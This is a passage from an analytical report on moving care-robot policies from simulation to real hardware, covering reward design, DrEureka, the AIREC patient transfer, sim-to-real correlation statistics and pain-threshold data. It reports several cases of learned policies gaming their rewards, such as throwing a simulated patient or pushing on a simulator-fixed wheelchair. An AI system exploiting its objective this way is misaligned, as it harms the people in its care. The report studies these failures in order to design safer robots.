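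Engineers commonly add penalties for large or rapidly changing commands, because violent movements tend to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. The reward in Bargellini and colleagues' study subtracts twice the distance to the target, a small penalty for speed and a larger one for acceleration. The weight of the acceleration penalty varies with distance, from about 0.36 per joint at the start to 0.12 halfway and 0.24 at the target, so jerky starts and stops are penalised most.

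Each penalty passes through the function tanh, which levels off at 1. If the program measures acceleration in radians per second squared, an acceleration of 3 incurs 99.5% of the maximum penalty, and an acceleration of 30 adds almost nothing more. This keeps training stable but penalises a violent jerk barely more than a hard one.

Smoothness penalties are hard to interpret in a care robot because they may reflect a resident's preference for smooth movement, but may also compensate for a poor motor model, like the force weights in the earlier examples. Aljalbout and colleagues describe studies that enforced smoothness through the training algorithm and found that this worked better than adding reward terms. With this approach, the reward can also be reserved for what people want.

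### Fine-tuning on the robot

A policy can also continue learning on the physical machine, as the TwinBridge laboratory robot did. Engineers can limit the risk by training only a small correction to a policy that already works.

The robot has to compute its reward from its own sensors during this practice, so every term must be measurable. It also has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. That may be acceptable with a test tube, but with a care recipient the engineer would need to set hard limits on every trial movement or have the robot practise on a dummy.

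### DrEureka

Reward penalties and randomisation ranges affect each other, and engineers used to tune both by hand. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, gave the whole job to GPT-4, then a leading language model. Their program works in four steps:

1. **Safety instruction.** The prompt tells the language model that the policy will run on a physical robot. For a four-legged Unitree Go1, it asks for steady movement, a torso height of about 0.34 m, a level body and smooth leg motion within the joints' limits.
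2. **Reward search.** The program runs Eureka's loop of writing, testing and revising rewards in simulation.
3. **Feasible physics ranges.** The program takes the best policy and changes one physical parameter at a time. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
4. **Randomisation.** The language model chooses which parameters to vary and picks narrower ranges within those limits. The program trains new policies with 16 such configurations.

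The third step makes the physics ranges depend on the reward, because a different reward would have produced a different policy with different weaknesses. This step does not measure the real robot. The initial policy passed at every extreme of the friction search, from 0 to 10, so the test did not narrow that range. The language model narrowed it to 0.5 to 5 and generated the explanation that this would cover surfaces such as tile, grass and dirt. Testing one parameter at a time also misses combinations, such as a heavy load on a slippery floor.

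The safety instruction changed the form of the reward as well as its terms. Without it, the language model wrote a sum of a speed term and two penalties, for abrupt commands and for rotation of the body. With it, the model wrote a product:

R = e^(−|v−2|) · e^(−5|z−0.34|) · e^(−5g) · L · e^(−0.1Δ)

where v is forward speed in m/s, z is torso height in metres, g measures tilt and Δ is the change in commands since the last step. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. In a sum, a robot can make up for bad posture with good speed. In this product, a torso 10 cm too low cuts the whole reward by 39%, and a single joint beyond its limit cuts it to zero for that step.

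The simulation-only reward had no term for height. In simulation, the robot trained with it reached 1.83 m/s by dragging three feet and a hip along the ground. The physical robot fell on its face at the starting line when it used the same behaviour. The reward with the safety instruction produced a slower gait in simulation, at 1.70 m/s, but the physical robot could walk with it.

The real-robot results on a 5-metre track show what the reward and the randomisation each contributed.

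| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-chosen | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human-chosen | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Full feasible ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | Random choice within feasible ranges | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| DrEureka | Language model, without feasible ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
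| DrEureka | Complete method, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Complete method, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Ma and colleagues report that DrEureka's policies moved forward 34% faster and travelled 20% farther than the human design across several terrains. On the lab track, the best policy was 39% faster and the average one 26% faster. Most of the gain seems to come from the randomisation. With the same human-chosen randomisation ranges, policies trained on the human-written reward reached 1.32 m/s and those trained on DrEureka's reached 1.35 m/s, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

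The average is a fairer basis for comparison than the best policy, because the researchers found the best of the 16 by running them all on the robot. They acknowledge having no way to choose it beforehand. When they withheld the feasible ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved dangerously, and many tripped the motors' power protection. Trying 16 policies is reasonable with a small robot on a track but much less so with one that lifts people.

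In a second test, a robot hand turned a cube for up to 20 seconds. The best policy rotated it 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 radians for the human-designed policy. The average policy rotated it 4.67 radians but dropped it after about 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20 seconds.

DrEureka also trained the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, which the simulator treated as rigid. The robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the lab and 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the randomised conditions were harsher. A policy can therefore work despite a known modelling error if its training is varied enough, although in the lab a person held a tether to keep the robot within a safe area.

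### After DrEureka

According to Li and colleagues, newer systems do more than write rewards. In some, a language model writes requirements in formal logic before training, and the system discards any that recordings of successful attempts do not support. In others, the model builds the whole training environment. AnyTask generates simulated tasks and controllers to demonstrate them, and policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 44% of attempts at eight real-world tasks.

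PyRUA-DataFarm rebuilds a task in simulation from one recording of the physical robot and writes a program that demonstrates the task. Vision-language-action models trained on 100 such demonstrations per task succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for models trained on the same number of human-operated demonstrations. When the researchers changed the tablecloth and lighting, the figures were 87 and 46.

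Here, a success check replaces the reward function, and only demonstrations that pass it enter the training data. Unless the check accounts for force, a rough demonstration that succeeds counts as much as a gentle one.

Rewards written by language models still produce strange movements. Li and colleagues report that in the BIRD benchmark's walking and crawling tasks for simulated humanoids, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The gait that failed to transfer to the Go1 was also unnatural.

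### AIREC: lifting a mannequin into a wheelchair

Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Into My Arms*, applied sim-to-real transfer to one of the most hazardous tasks in care, moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Their robot, AIREC, is a humanoid on a wheeled base with 35 controllable movements. In simulation, it learned to lift a jointed model of a person, carry it and lower it into the wheelchair. Training took about an hour on one graphics card, which ran 2,048 simulated scenes at once.

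The reward adds up the following terms:

| Term | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| Reach | Bringing eight points on the robot close to matching points on the patient |
| Transport | Moving the patient's shoulders, thighs and waist along a suggested path |
| Placement | Each improvement in the patient's position near the seat |
| Reset | Returning the torso, arms and head to rest once the patient is seated |
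| Bonuses | Seating the patient, then returning to rest with the patient still in place |
| Stability | A penalty of 1,000 for coming too close to tipping over |

In the reach term, the score for a distance d is 1 − tanh(d/k). Miller and colleagues set the score at the starting distance to 0.05 and solved for k, rather than tuning it by trial and error. For a starting distance of 1 m, this gives k ≈ 0.55 m.

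A second function multiplies the transport term:

σ = 1 / (1 + e^((d − 0.3)/k))

Here d is the largest distance in metres between the robot's hands or forearms and their matching points on the patient, and k controls how sharply the function changes. σ is 0.5 when d is 0.3 m and falls towards zero as d increases. The robot therefore gets almost no reward for moving a patient it is not holding close.

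The placement term rewards improvement because an earlier version, which rewarded good placement at every step, led the robot to rush to the seat and position the patient carelessly. The changes in placement from step to step add up to the total improvement, much as in potential-based shaping. The intermediate values don't cancel exactly, because training discounts later rewards by 1% per step and the term omits that factor.

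Miller and colleagues also trained a simpler version for comparison. Its policies received data on the robot's joints and hands, and its reward was based on the distances from hands to patient and from patient to wheelchair, neither of which penalises a throw. In the harder scene, which had an obstacle and a more distant wheelchair, only one of the five trained policies succeeded. One carried the patient upside down by the ankles, two launched the patient into the air and one flipped the patient through 360 degrees. In the easier scene, some policies lifted the patient by one thigh or by the head. With the full reward, all five policies used the same basic hold in both scenes.

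This is strong evidence that the added structure matters, but the comparison is with a reduced version of the same method, not a competing system. Miller and colleagues matched the robot's hands to the patient's left shoulder and thigh because they expected this to be more comfortable. None of the reward terms measures discomfort, force on the patient or support for the head.

The missing force term matters more when training includes disturbances. To imitate spasms, the researchers pushed the simulated patient's chest with 300 to 500 N at random, on average once every ten time steps. The policy learned to hold the patient closer and more securely, without any reward for doing so. Nothing in the reward limited how tightly it held, so the more robust policy may press harder than a person would accept.

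#### From the simulator to the bedroom

For the physical test, the team used a 155 cm plastic training mannequin weighing 15 kg, with its wrists and knees loosely wrapped together. They recorded the robot's movements in simulation and replayed them open-loop on AIREC. The robot followed the recording whatever happened to the mannequin, although separate safety systems could halt it. It completed the transfer with the wheelchair in two positions, and nobody intervened during the movement.

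The team met five problems on the way:

- **Motor controller.** The simulator assumed a simple formula for torque, while AIREC used a controller whose exact equations the team did not know. The mismatch grew with speed. Joint positions followed their commands with only a small lag, but the torques differed substantially from the simulated ones. The team replayed the recording at a third of its original speed.
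- **Balance.** AIREC stops if the point where its weight and motion effectively press on the floor leaves a 12 cm square. The team added the same limit to the simulator, along with the stability penalty.
- **Wheelchair forces.** The simulated wheelchair was fixed to the floor, so some policies pushed hard against it to help seat the patient. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. The team enlarged the chair's invisible collision surfaces in the simulator, which taught the robot to keep clear.
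- **Scene alignment.** The bed, wheelchair and mannequin had to match their simulated positions and shapes, because a replayed movement cannot adjust to a difference.
- **Safety stops.** Several joints came close to their limits while lowering the mannequin, and the robot often halted. The team could not solve this directly.

Replaying the motion at a third of the speed reduces accelerations to a ninth of their original values, which lowers the forces caused by sudden movement. The force needed to hold the mannequin against gravity stays the same, but the robot has to supply it for three times as long.

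The wheelchair problem would have been hard to find from the scores, because pushing on the chair helped the robot complete its task and the simulated chair could not move or tip. The team changed the simulated scene to prevent the contact. They could also have simulated a movable chair or penalised force on it. A penalty would have allowed light contact but required another weight in the utility function.

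Replaying the same recording sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Miller and colleagues do not report the number of trials or a success rate, so the study cannot show how reliable the transfer is. They describe the study as "not a full closed-loop hardware validation study". In closed-loop control, the policy would respond to the sensors throughout the lift. The policy's ability to handle bodies of 11 to 33 kg and unexpected pushes has therefore been shown only in simulation.

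AIREC did not lift a person. Miller and colleagues estimate that holding a 50 kg person would require about 375 Nm from each shoulder motor, but its shoulder motors are rated at 220 Nm. They also consider touch sensing over the whole body essential for safety and comfort. Earlier Japanese robots, including RIBA, transferred people between 2006 and 2015, but a caregiver had to help with parts of the movement, such as lifting the legs.

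### Exoskeletons and the wearer's effort

Exoskeletons are a useful comparison because researchers can tune them while people wear them. In *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, the device adjusted its assistance to minimise the wearer's energy use, estimated from their breathing, while they walked at 1.25 m/s. This estimate was the only term in the utility function, so no simulator had to predict how the wearer would respond.

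Such tuning takes a long time. The three participants in *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* were able-bodied experts who had each already spent more than 70 hours on it. *Coupled exoskeleton assistance simplifies control and maintains metabolic benefits* reports that a single evaluation takes several minutes of walking, which is one reason to use simulation. At five minutes each, 70 hours would allow 840 evaluations, fewer than the number of scenes AIREC's simulator runs at once.

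A model can replace many of these measurements. Mohammadzadeh Gonabadi, Pipinos and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing hip exoskeleton assistance pattern based on machine learning and simulation algorithms*, trained one on data from ten healthy adults to predict energy use from the strength and timing of the assistance. A computer can then search for the setting with the lowest predicted energy use. The utility function itself is then subject to the reality gap, because its score is a prediction about a person's body. For someone recovering from a stroke, a model of healthy adults could recommend the wrong assistance even if the exoskeleton's motors behaved exactly as simulated. Scoring by energy use also leaves out things the wearer may care about more, such as feeling stable.

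### Learned policies or model-based control

A model-based controller chooses the robot's movements using equations that describe the robot and the person. Miller and colleagues cite such systems that help people stand, reposition an arm or turn a patient onto one side. They argue that these controllers offer valuable safety guarantees but need an accurate model, which makes them harder to use when a person moves unpredictably. A learned policy can respond to conditions that no engineer wrote equations for, as long as its training included similar ones.

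On current evidence, the case for learned policies is weaker than this suggests. AIREC adapted to different bodies only in simulation, and its physical movements were fixed in advance. The cable robot described earlier also adapts, and does so on hardware, by continually recalculating its plan while it supports a person. However, supporting an upright person is simpler than lifting one out of bed.

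The cable robot keeps each commanded tension within its hard limits even if its model of the body is wrong. It cannot guarantee that the person stays balanced if the model is wrong, because predicting balance requires the model. A neural network usually lacks even the first guarantee. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in what the robot senses could lead to an unsafe action.

They suggest combining the two approaches. A learned policy could propose a movement, and a model-based controller could keep it within limits on force, speed and balance. AIREC's emergency stops are already a crude version of this, halting the robot when a joint or its balance exceeds a limit. The stops often came while the robot was lowering the mannequin into the chair. Halting there could leave a patient suspended above the seat, so a safe controller would also need a way to finish lowering them.

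## Testing whether simulated scores predict physical results

AIREC's lift showed that one movement from a simulator could work on a physical robot. An engineer who tunes weights in a simulator makes the broader assumption that the settings with the best simulated scores will also do best on the robot. To test this, the engineer can run several policies or weight settings in the simulator and on the robot, then compare the results.

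### Correlation, rank violations and bias

Suppose an engineer trains four bathing policies with different weights on force. The engineer tests each one in matching simulated and physical scenes, using the same definition of success in both.

| Weight setting | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 74% |
| C | 60% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 30% |

The most common summary is the Pearson correlation. Aljalbout and colleagues credit Kadian and colleagues with introducing it for this purpose, as the sim-to-real correlation coefficient:

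r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ is the simulated result of policy i, yᵢ is its physical result, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. An r of 1 means the results lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The four settings give r = 0.96.

That sounds excellent, yet the simulator picks the wrong winner, because A does best in simulation and B on the robot. A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, captures such mistakes:

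MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| · [the two worlds order i and j differently]

The square bracket again equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. *SimFoundry* (2026) explains that the penalty grows with the difference in physical results between the policies that the simulator misorders. In the example, A and B each contribute 0.04 and the others contribute nothing, so the average is 0.02. The engineer who trusts the simulator loses four percentage points of success, which may not matter much.

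Adding 20 points to every simulated result would leave both measures unchanged, so neither shows that the simulator is too optimistic. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for surgical robots in a learned simulator, therefore also uses the mean bias error, the average of xᵢ − yᵢ. It is 11.5 points here. That bias is acceptable for choosing between weights but not for deciding whether the robot is good enough to use.

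The physical results are uncertain too. If a policy truly succeeds 70% of the time, its measured success rate over ten trials has a standard error of about 14 points, so A and B could easily swap ranks by chance. The engineer would need roughly 2,000 physical trials of each setting to reliably detect a true difference between 70% and 74%.

### How well recent simulators do

Some recent studies report very high correlations between simulated and physical success. *Tacinf* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of a policy for a gripper with touch sensors and found a correlation of 0.998, with a mean maximum rank violation of 0.010. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks in simulated reconstructions of physical scenes, with no rank violations. But it compared only three policies, so a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right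 on a given task one time in six. Simulated success was also 7 to 14 points lower than physical success in all but one case.

Researchers can get more data points by pooling tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) computes its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, because a correlation over the four methods on any one task would be unstable. But if one task is easy both in simulation and on the physical robot, and another is hard in both, the pooled correlation will be high even when the simulated scores do not distinguish the methods on either task. *H2RBench* partly guards against this by also reporting rank violations within tasks.

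The choice of policies matters for the same reason. A simulator can easily separate a policy that almost always fails from one that almost always succeeds. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation can be unstable when policies have similar physical success rates. Late in tuning, an engineer has discarded the bad weights and is left with similar policies. A correlation of 0.99 across quite different policies is therefore weak evidence that the same simulator can show whether a force weight of 0.05 or 0.06 is better.

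Precise contact seems to make prediction harder. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and physical success was 0.96 on general manipulation tasks but 0.74 across all tasks. When handling a pair of glasses, the robot could recover from some simulated errors by trying again, but a failed placement might fold the legs and leave the glasses in a position the policy had never encountered. Dressing someone presents similar risks, because a sleeve that catches on a thumb changes the rest of the task.

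Engineers can also train a simulator on recordings, instead of writing its physics by hand, to predict what the robot's cameras will see after each action. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four kinds of policy on pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping a pile. Simulated and physical performance correlated strongly on all four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three. The comparison included half-trained versions of each policy, which probably widened the range of performance and made a strong correlation easier to get. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that learned video models are still prone to hallucination. Their predicted images, like the video clips discussed earlier, don't show force.

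### Success transfers better than safety

These correlations mostly concern whether the robot finished its task. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also measured whether the robot broke a safety rule along the way, for example by knocking over an object before opening a drawer. They tested three policies in four settings, with 30 simulated and 30 physical runs for each of the twelve combinations.

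| Measure | Correlation between simulation and robot |
|---|---|
| Task success | 0.91 |
| Success without breaking a rule | 0.88 |
| Rate of rule violations | 0.09 |

The simulator ranked the policies correctly by safe success in all four settings, but its violation rates had almost no relation to the physical ones. The policy with the higher violation rate in simulation also had the higher rate on the robot in only two of six cases. The same kinds of accident happened in simulation and on the robot, so the simulator was useful for discovering what could go wrong but not for estimating how often.

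Simulators may still be able to predict harm despite the 0.09. Peng and colleagues matched the physical scenes only approximately, and an operator judged the physical runs while software judged the simulated ones. Thirty runs are also few for measuring an uncommon event. For a policy with a true violation rate of 10%, the measured rate would have a standard error of more than 5 percentage points, which could hide a real relation between simulated and physical rates. Still, the study gives engineers no grounds for treating a simulated harm rate as an estimate of the physical one.

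The problem is milder for force. For four of their policies, Wu and colleagues measured how hard the gripper squeezed after an instruction to act gently or firmly. On all three tasks, the average force was higher for "firm" than for "gentle" both in the simulator and on the robot, but the absolute forces differed between the two. A utility term that only has to rank a gentle grip above a firm one might therefore transfer to the robot, but a 35 N limit would not, because it depends on the absolute force.

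### RoboCoach's matched results

*From Digital to Physical* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboCoach, a system that uses a language model to develop robot policies. The model writes training code, starts the training, and then revises the code using error messages, learning curves and written descriptions of videos of the robot at work. The researchers compared RoboCoach's policies with human-engineered references on four tasks, in simulation and in two robot laboratories.

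| Task | Simulation, reference | Simulation, RoboCoach | Robot, reference | Robot, RoboCoach | Physical trials of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto a plate | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 10 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Container onto a plate | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 18 |
| Hitting a block with a hammer | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 18 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.68 | |

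The average scores agree closely, rising from 0.53 with the reference policies to 0.64 with RoboCoach in simulation, and from 0.51 to 0.68 on the robots. The scores for individual tasks agree much less. The reference policy for the banana scored 42 points lower on the robot than in simulation, and the one for the hammer scored 42 points higher, so these errors cancel in the average. Across all eight pairs of results, the Pearson correlation is about −0.1. The simulated scores therefore predicted poorly which tasks would go well on the robots, although they were correctly higher for RoboCoach on every task.

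RoboCoach's policies did better than the references in physical tests, but the number of trials was small. With the banana, they succeeded four times and the references three. Over all four tasks, they succeeded in 42 of 56 trials and the references in 32. The difference is about two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though that possibility is not remote.

Simulation alone did not produce the gains. For the hammer and the container, the researchers fine-tuned the physical policies only on recordings from the robot. The results therefore show that a way of developing policies worked in both simulation and the physical world, not that a finished policy could be moved between them. RoboCoach also received videos from the physical robot during fine-tuning in both laboratories.

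More importantly for care, Lei and colleagues recorded only success or failure, so a rough success counts as much as a gentle one, as in the test on recorded movements. If a robot washes an arm with 5 N under one weight setting and 25 N under another, equal success rates cannot show whether the force term works or whether its weight matches what the person wants. They acknowledge that binary success does not fully measure near misses or safety-critical failures. To test a preference term, the engineer has to compare the term itself, such as peak force, and then ask people whether lower values feel better.

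### Correcting many simulated trials with a few physical ones

If simulated scores are biased, an engineer can use a small number of physical trials to estimate the bias and subtract it. The statistical method is called prediction-powered inference, and Badithela and colleagues adapted it to robots. The engineer draws n scenes at random and runs the policy in each of them twice, once on the robot and once in the simulator. The policy then runs in N further scenes in the simulator only. The estimate of its average physical performance is

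μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) Σ fⱼ

where Yᵢ is the physical score in scene i and fᵢ is the simulated score in the same scene. The first sum covers the paired scenes and measures the simulator's bias. The second covers the extra simulated scenes.

Suppose a feeding robot succeeds in 14 of 20 physical trials (70%), while the simulator predicts 17 successes (85%) in the same scenes. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by 15 percentage points. In 1,000 further simulated scenes, the robot succeeds 80% of the time, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 15 = 65%. This is lower than the 70% achieved in the physical trials because those 20 scenes were, according to the simulator, slightly easier than average.

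Whether this beats using the 20 physical trials alone depends on how often the two worlds agree scene by scene. Here are two simulators that both predict 17 successes:

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both worlds | 14 | 11 |
| Success only in simulation | 3 | 6 |
| Success only on the robot | 0 | 3 |
| Failure in both worlds | 3 | 0 |
| Standard error of the corrected estimate | 8 points | 15 points |

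The estimate from the 20 physical trials alone has a standard error of about 10 points. Simulator 1 reduces this error enough to make 20 physical trials roughly as informative as 32. Simulator 2 makes the estimate worse, even though it has the same average as Simulator 1.

The method helps only if Y − f varies less from scene to scene than Y does. When simulated and physical scores are equally spread out, their correlation across scenes must exceed 0.5. The correlations above were calculated across policies instead. A simulator could rank eight policies perfectly and still fail to predict which spoonfuls a given policy will spill.

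Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For each physical run, they averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions to steady the simulator's prediction. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. Its simulated and physical results had a correlation of 0.72 across objects. With 60 paired evaluations and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method required over 25% fewer physical trials. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%. When the researchers kept only the three easier starting positions for that policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared.

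A saving of a quarter is useful but modest, and simulating more scenes soon stops helping because the uncertainty in the bias comes from the paired trials, and more simulations cannot remove it. The engineer also needs to estimate the bias separately for each policy, because one policy may exploit the simulator's errors more than another. The physical scenes must also be a random sample. If staff run the physical trials only with calm, cooperative residents, the corrected estimate will apply only to residents like them.

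*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to any score between 0 and 1, not just to successes and failures. An engineer could therefore use the share of strokes that stay below a force limit, or the whole utility function after rescaling. Even a resident's comfort rating could serve as Y if the simulator produced some prediction of it. A poor prediction would not bias the estimate, but it would not reduce the number of trials needed.

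### How many trials rare harm requires

Suppose a robot completes 100 physical trials without hurting anyone. If the trials are independent and each has probability p of harm, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% at p = 0.0295, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3%. A robot that injured someone in one of every 40 trials on average would have an 8% chance of completing all 100 without an injury.

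For n trials without harm, the bound is approximately 3/n.

| Trials without harm | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a single injury. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of testing. If one injury occurs, the engineer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. Even a good robot, with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, has about a 26% chance of failing by bad luck, because it causes at least one injury in 3,000 trials.

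The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. If the engineer changes a weight after 2,000 trials, those trials don't measure how the changed robot behaves. Repeated trials with the same people also provide less information than the same number of trials with different people. If a robot's grip bruises one resident in 20, those with unusually fragile skin, and never harms anyone else, a test with ten residents has a 60% chance of including nobody with fragile skin. In that case, 300 trials with each resident would produce 3,000 harmless trials and a very misleading bound.

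Prediction-powered inference offers little help here. After 100 paired trials with no harm in either the simulator or the physical tests, the estimated bias is zero, but up to 3% of physical trials could still involve a kind of harm that the simulator misses. Running the simulator another million times would not lower that figure. It is more practical to measure something that varies from trial to trial, such as peak force, and see how close it comes to a dangerous level. The engineer still has to know which quantities lead to harm and make an assumption about forces that the tests never reached.

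### Checking simulated people

A simulated person is harder to validate than a simulated arm, because people respond to what the robot does. In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) built a separate simulator for each of 22 older adults with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment at a day-care centre. The patients did cognitive exercises on a physical board, first with a therapist and later with a robot that offered different levels of help through speech, gestures and facial expressions.

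Andriella and colleagues built a probabilistic model of how each patient would respond, using the therapist's knowledge of the patient and data from the first sessions. The robot learned its policy from sessions simulated with this model, and the software updated the model after every session with the robot. The researchers aimed to compare patients' performance with the robot to their performance with the therapist and to the simulator's estimates. They report that the robot kept performance stable during the sessions, more so than the therapist did, and that its help eventually matched the therapist's preferences.

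Stability was the aim because people get bored by exercises that are too easy and frustrated by ones that are too hard. Encouragingly, a robot could learn from simulated patients and then work autonomously with real ones. But the patients had practised with the therapist before they met the robot, which could have steadied their performance. The results also reflect the whole system, including the therapist's knowledge, so they don't establish how accurate the simulated patients were.

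A simulator can match a patient's average performance and still be wrong about how the patient responds to help. Suppose a patient gets 50% of moves right without a hint and 90% with one, and the therapist gives hints half the time. The patient's average is 70%. A simulated patient who gets 70% right with or without a hint has the same average. A robot trained with this simulated patient would learn that hints are useless, and if it were penalized even slightly for interrupting, it would learn never to give one. The same applies to medication reminders. The simulator should therefore predict each patient's performance in the next session separately for each level of help.

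Unusual movements need a different kind of test. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may take advantage of wrong assumptions about human behaviour, and a robot that has only ever fed a simulated person who sits still may depend on that stillness. Sampling more typical movements is a slow way to find out. An engineer can instead have a program search for a human movement h that minimises

J(π, h) + λD(h)

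where J is the policy's score when the person moves that way, D measures how far the movement is from recorded human movements, and λ sets how much this distance counts. With λ at zero, the search may find that the robot fails when the person's head spins round, which is of no interest. At higher values, it may find that the robot fails when the person turns away to cough. By varying λ, the engineer can see how unusual a movement has to be before the robot does harm, and then repeat the worst plausible cases on an instrumented dummy.

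Such a search finds failures but cannot estimate how often they will happen. It also depends heavily on whose movements were recorded. If the recordings come only from healthy adults, D will treat a tremor or a spasm as unnatural, and the search will avoid the movements that a care robot is most likely to encounter.

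## Collecting the data on people that the simulator lacks

Recorded movements are only one kind of data that has to come from people. To set the force and autonomy terms, an engineer also needs to know how hard a robot can press before it hurts the resident and how much the resident minds a call to the nurse. The reward functions described so far use their designers' assumptions instead, such as the preferred force of 1.5 to 3.5 N on an itch in Assistax. Replacing those assumptions would take at least the following measurements.

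| Term | How to measure it | Whom to sample | What existing data lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force and pressure | Press on each body site with rising force and stop at first pain; for frail people, record the forces that skilled carers use | People with thin skin, paralysis or a tendency to bruise | People over 67 or in poor health |
| Pain and comfort | Ratings and observed reactions during washing, dressing or feeding | People who receive that care | Forces too gentle to hurt, and repeated contact |
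| Approach distance and speed | Let the robot approach until the person asks it to stop, in each setting | Residents and patients, including those who see or hear poorly | Care recipients' own judgements |
| Effects of missed medicines | Clinicians' estimates for each drug and patient, and logs of doses taken after each kind of reminder | People who take that medicine | How a reminder or a call to the nurse changes what people do |
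| Refusals | Log what the robot offered, what the person said or did, and what they think of it later | People who do refuse, including those who refuse without words | Actual refusals, as opposed to opinions about refusing |
| Autonomy, safety and privacy | Interviews to find the conflicts, then choices between concrete options | Care recipients first, with staff and relatives counted separately | People with dementia, and people who have lived with a robot |

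### Where the ISO force limits come from

The best-known limits on how hard a robot may press on a person come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people and lists maximum forces and pressures for each region of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) explains that when ISO revised a related standard, ISO 10218-2, in 2025, it included these limits unchanged in Annex M. An engineer who cites the 2025 standard is therefore still relying on the older data.

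Some of those data come from a University of Mainz study for the DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance association. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metal workers. At each of 29 points on the body, a machine pressed a small plunger against the skin with steadily rising force to find the force at which the person first felt pain.

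Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 N, but the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 9 N or less and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 N or more. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N, and the most and least sensitive tenths had thresholds of at most 35 N and at least 102 N. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds than the others.

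These results cast doubt on Assistive Gym's 10 N threshold for penalizing high force near the target. A robot that pressed on the jaw with 10 N of force through a similar plunger would hurt more than a tenth of healthy adults. A soft washcloth would spread the force and hurt fewer of them, so the engineer has to record the contact area along with the force.

The other limits have weaker support. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, by researchers at the Fraunhofer IFF institute and two partner organisations, explains that the Mainz study supplied pressure limits for a fairly sharp part that clamps the body. The limits for blunt contact and blows came from a literature survey, and ISO considers them preliminary.

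The Fraunhofer researchers therefore ran their own tests on 112 people, at 28 points on the body. They pressed on the participants with a hand-cranked machine and struck them with a pendulum, swinging it a little faster each time until the participant reported slight pain. The participants wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The study produced about 29,000 measurements, which makes it a much better basis for limits on blows than the literature survey.

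### Frail skin and people who cannot move away

Neither study tested the people a care robot would touch most. DGUV warns that the Mainz results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". The Fraunhofer researchers accepted only people of working age, from 16 to 67, and excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications or bias the results. Age made little difference in the Mainz study, but the sample included nobody over 66, so we can infer little from that finding about a resident of 85.

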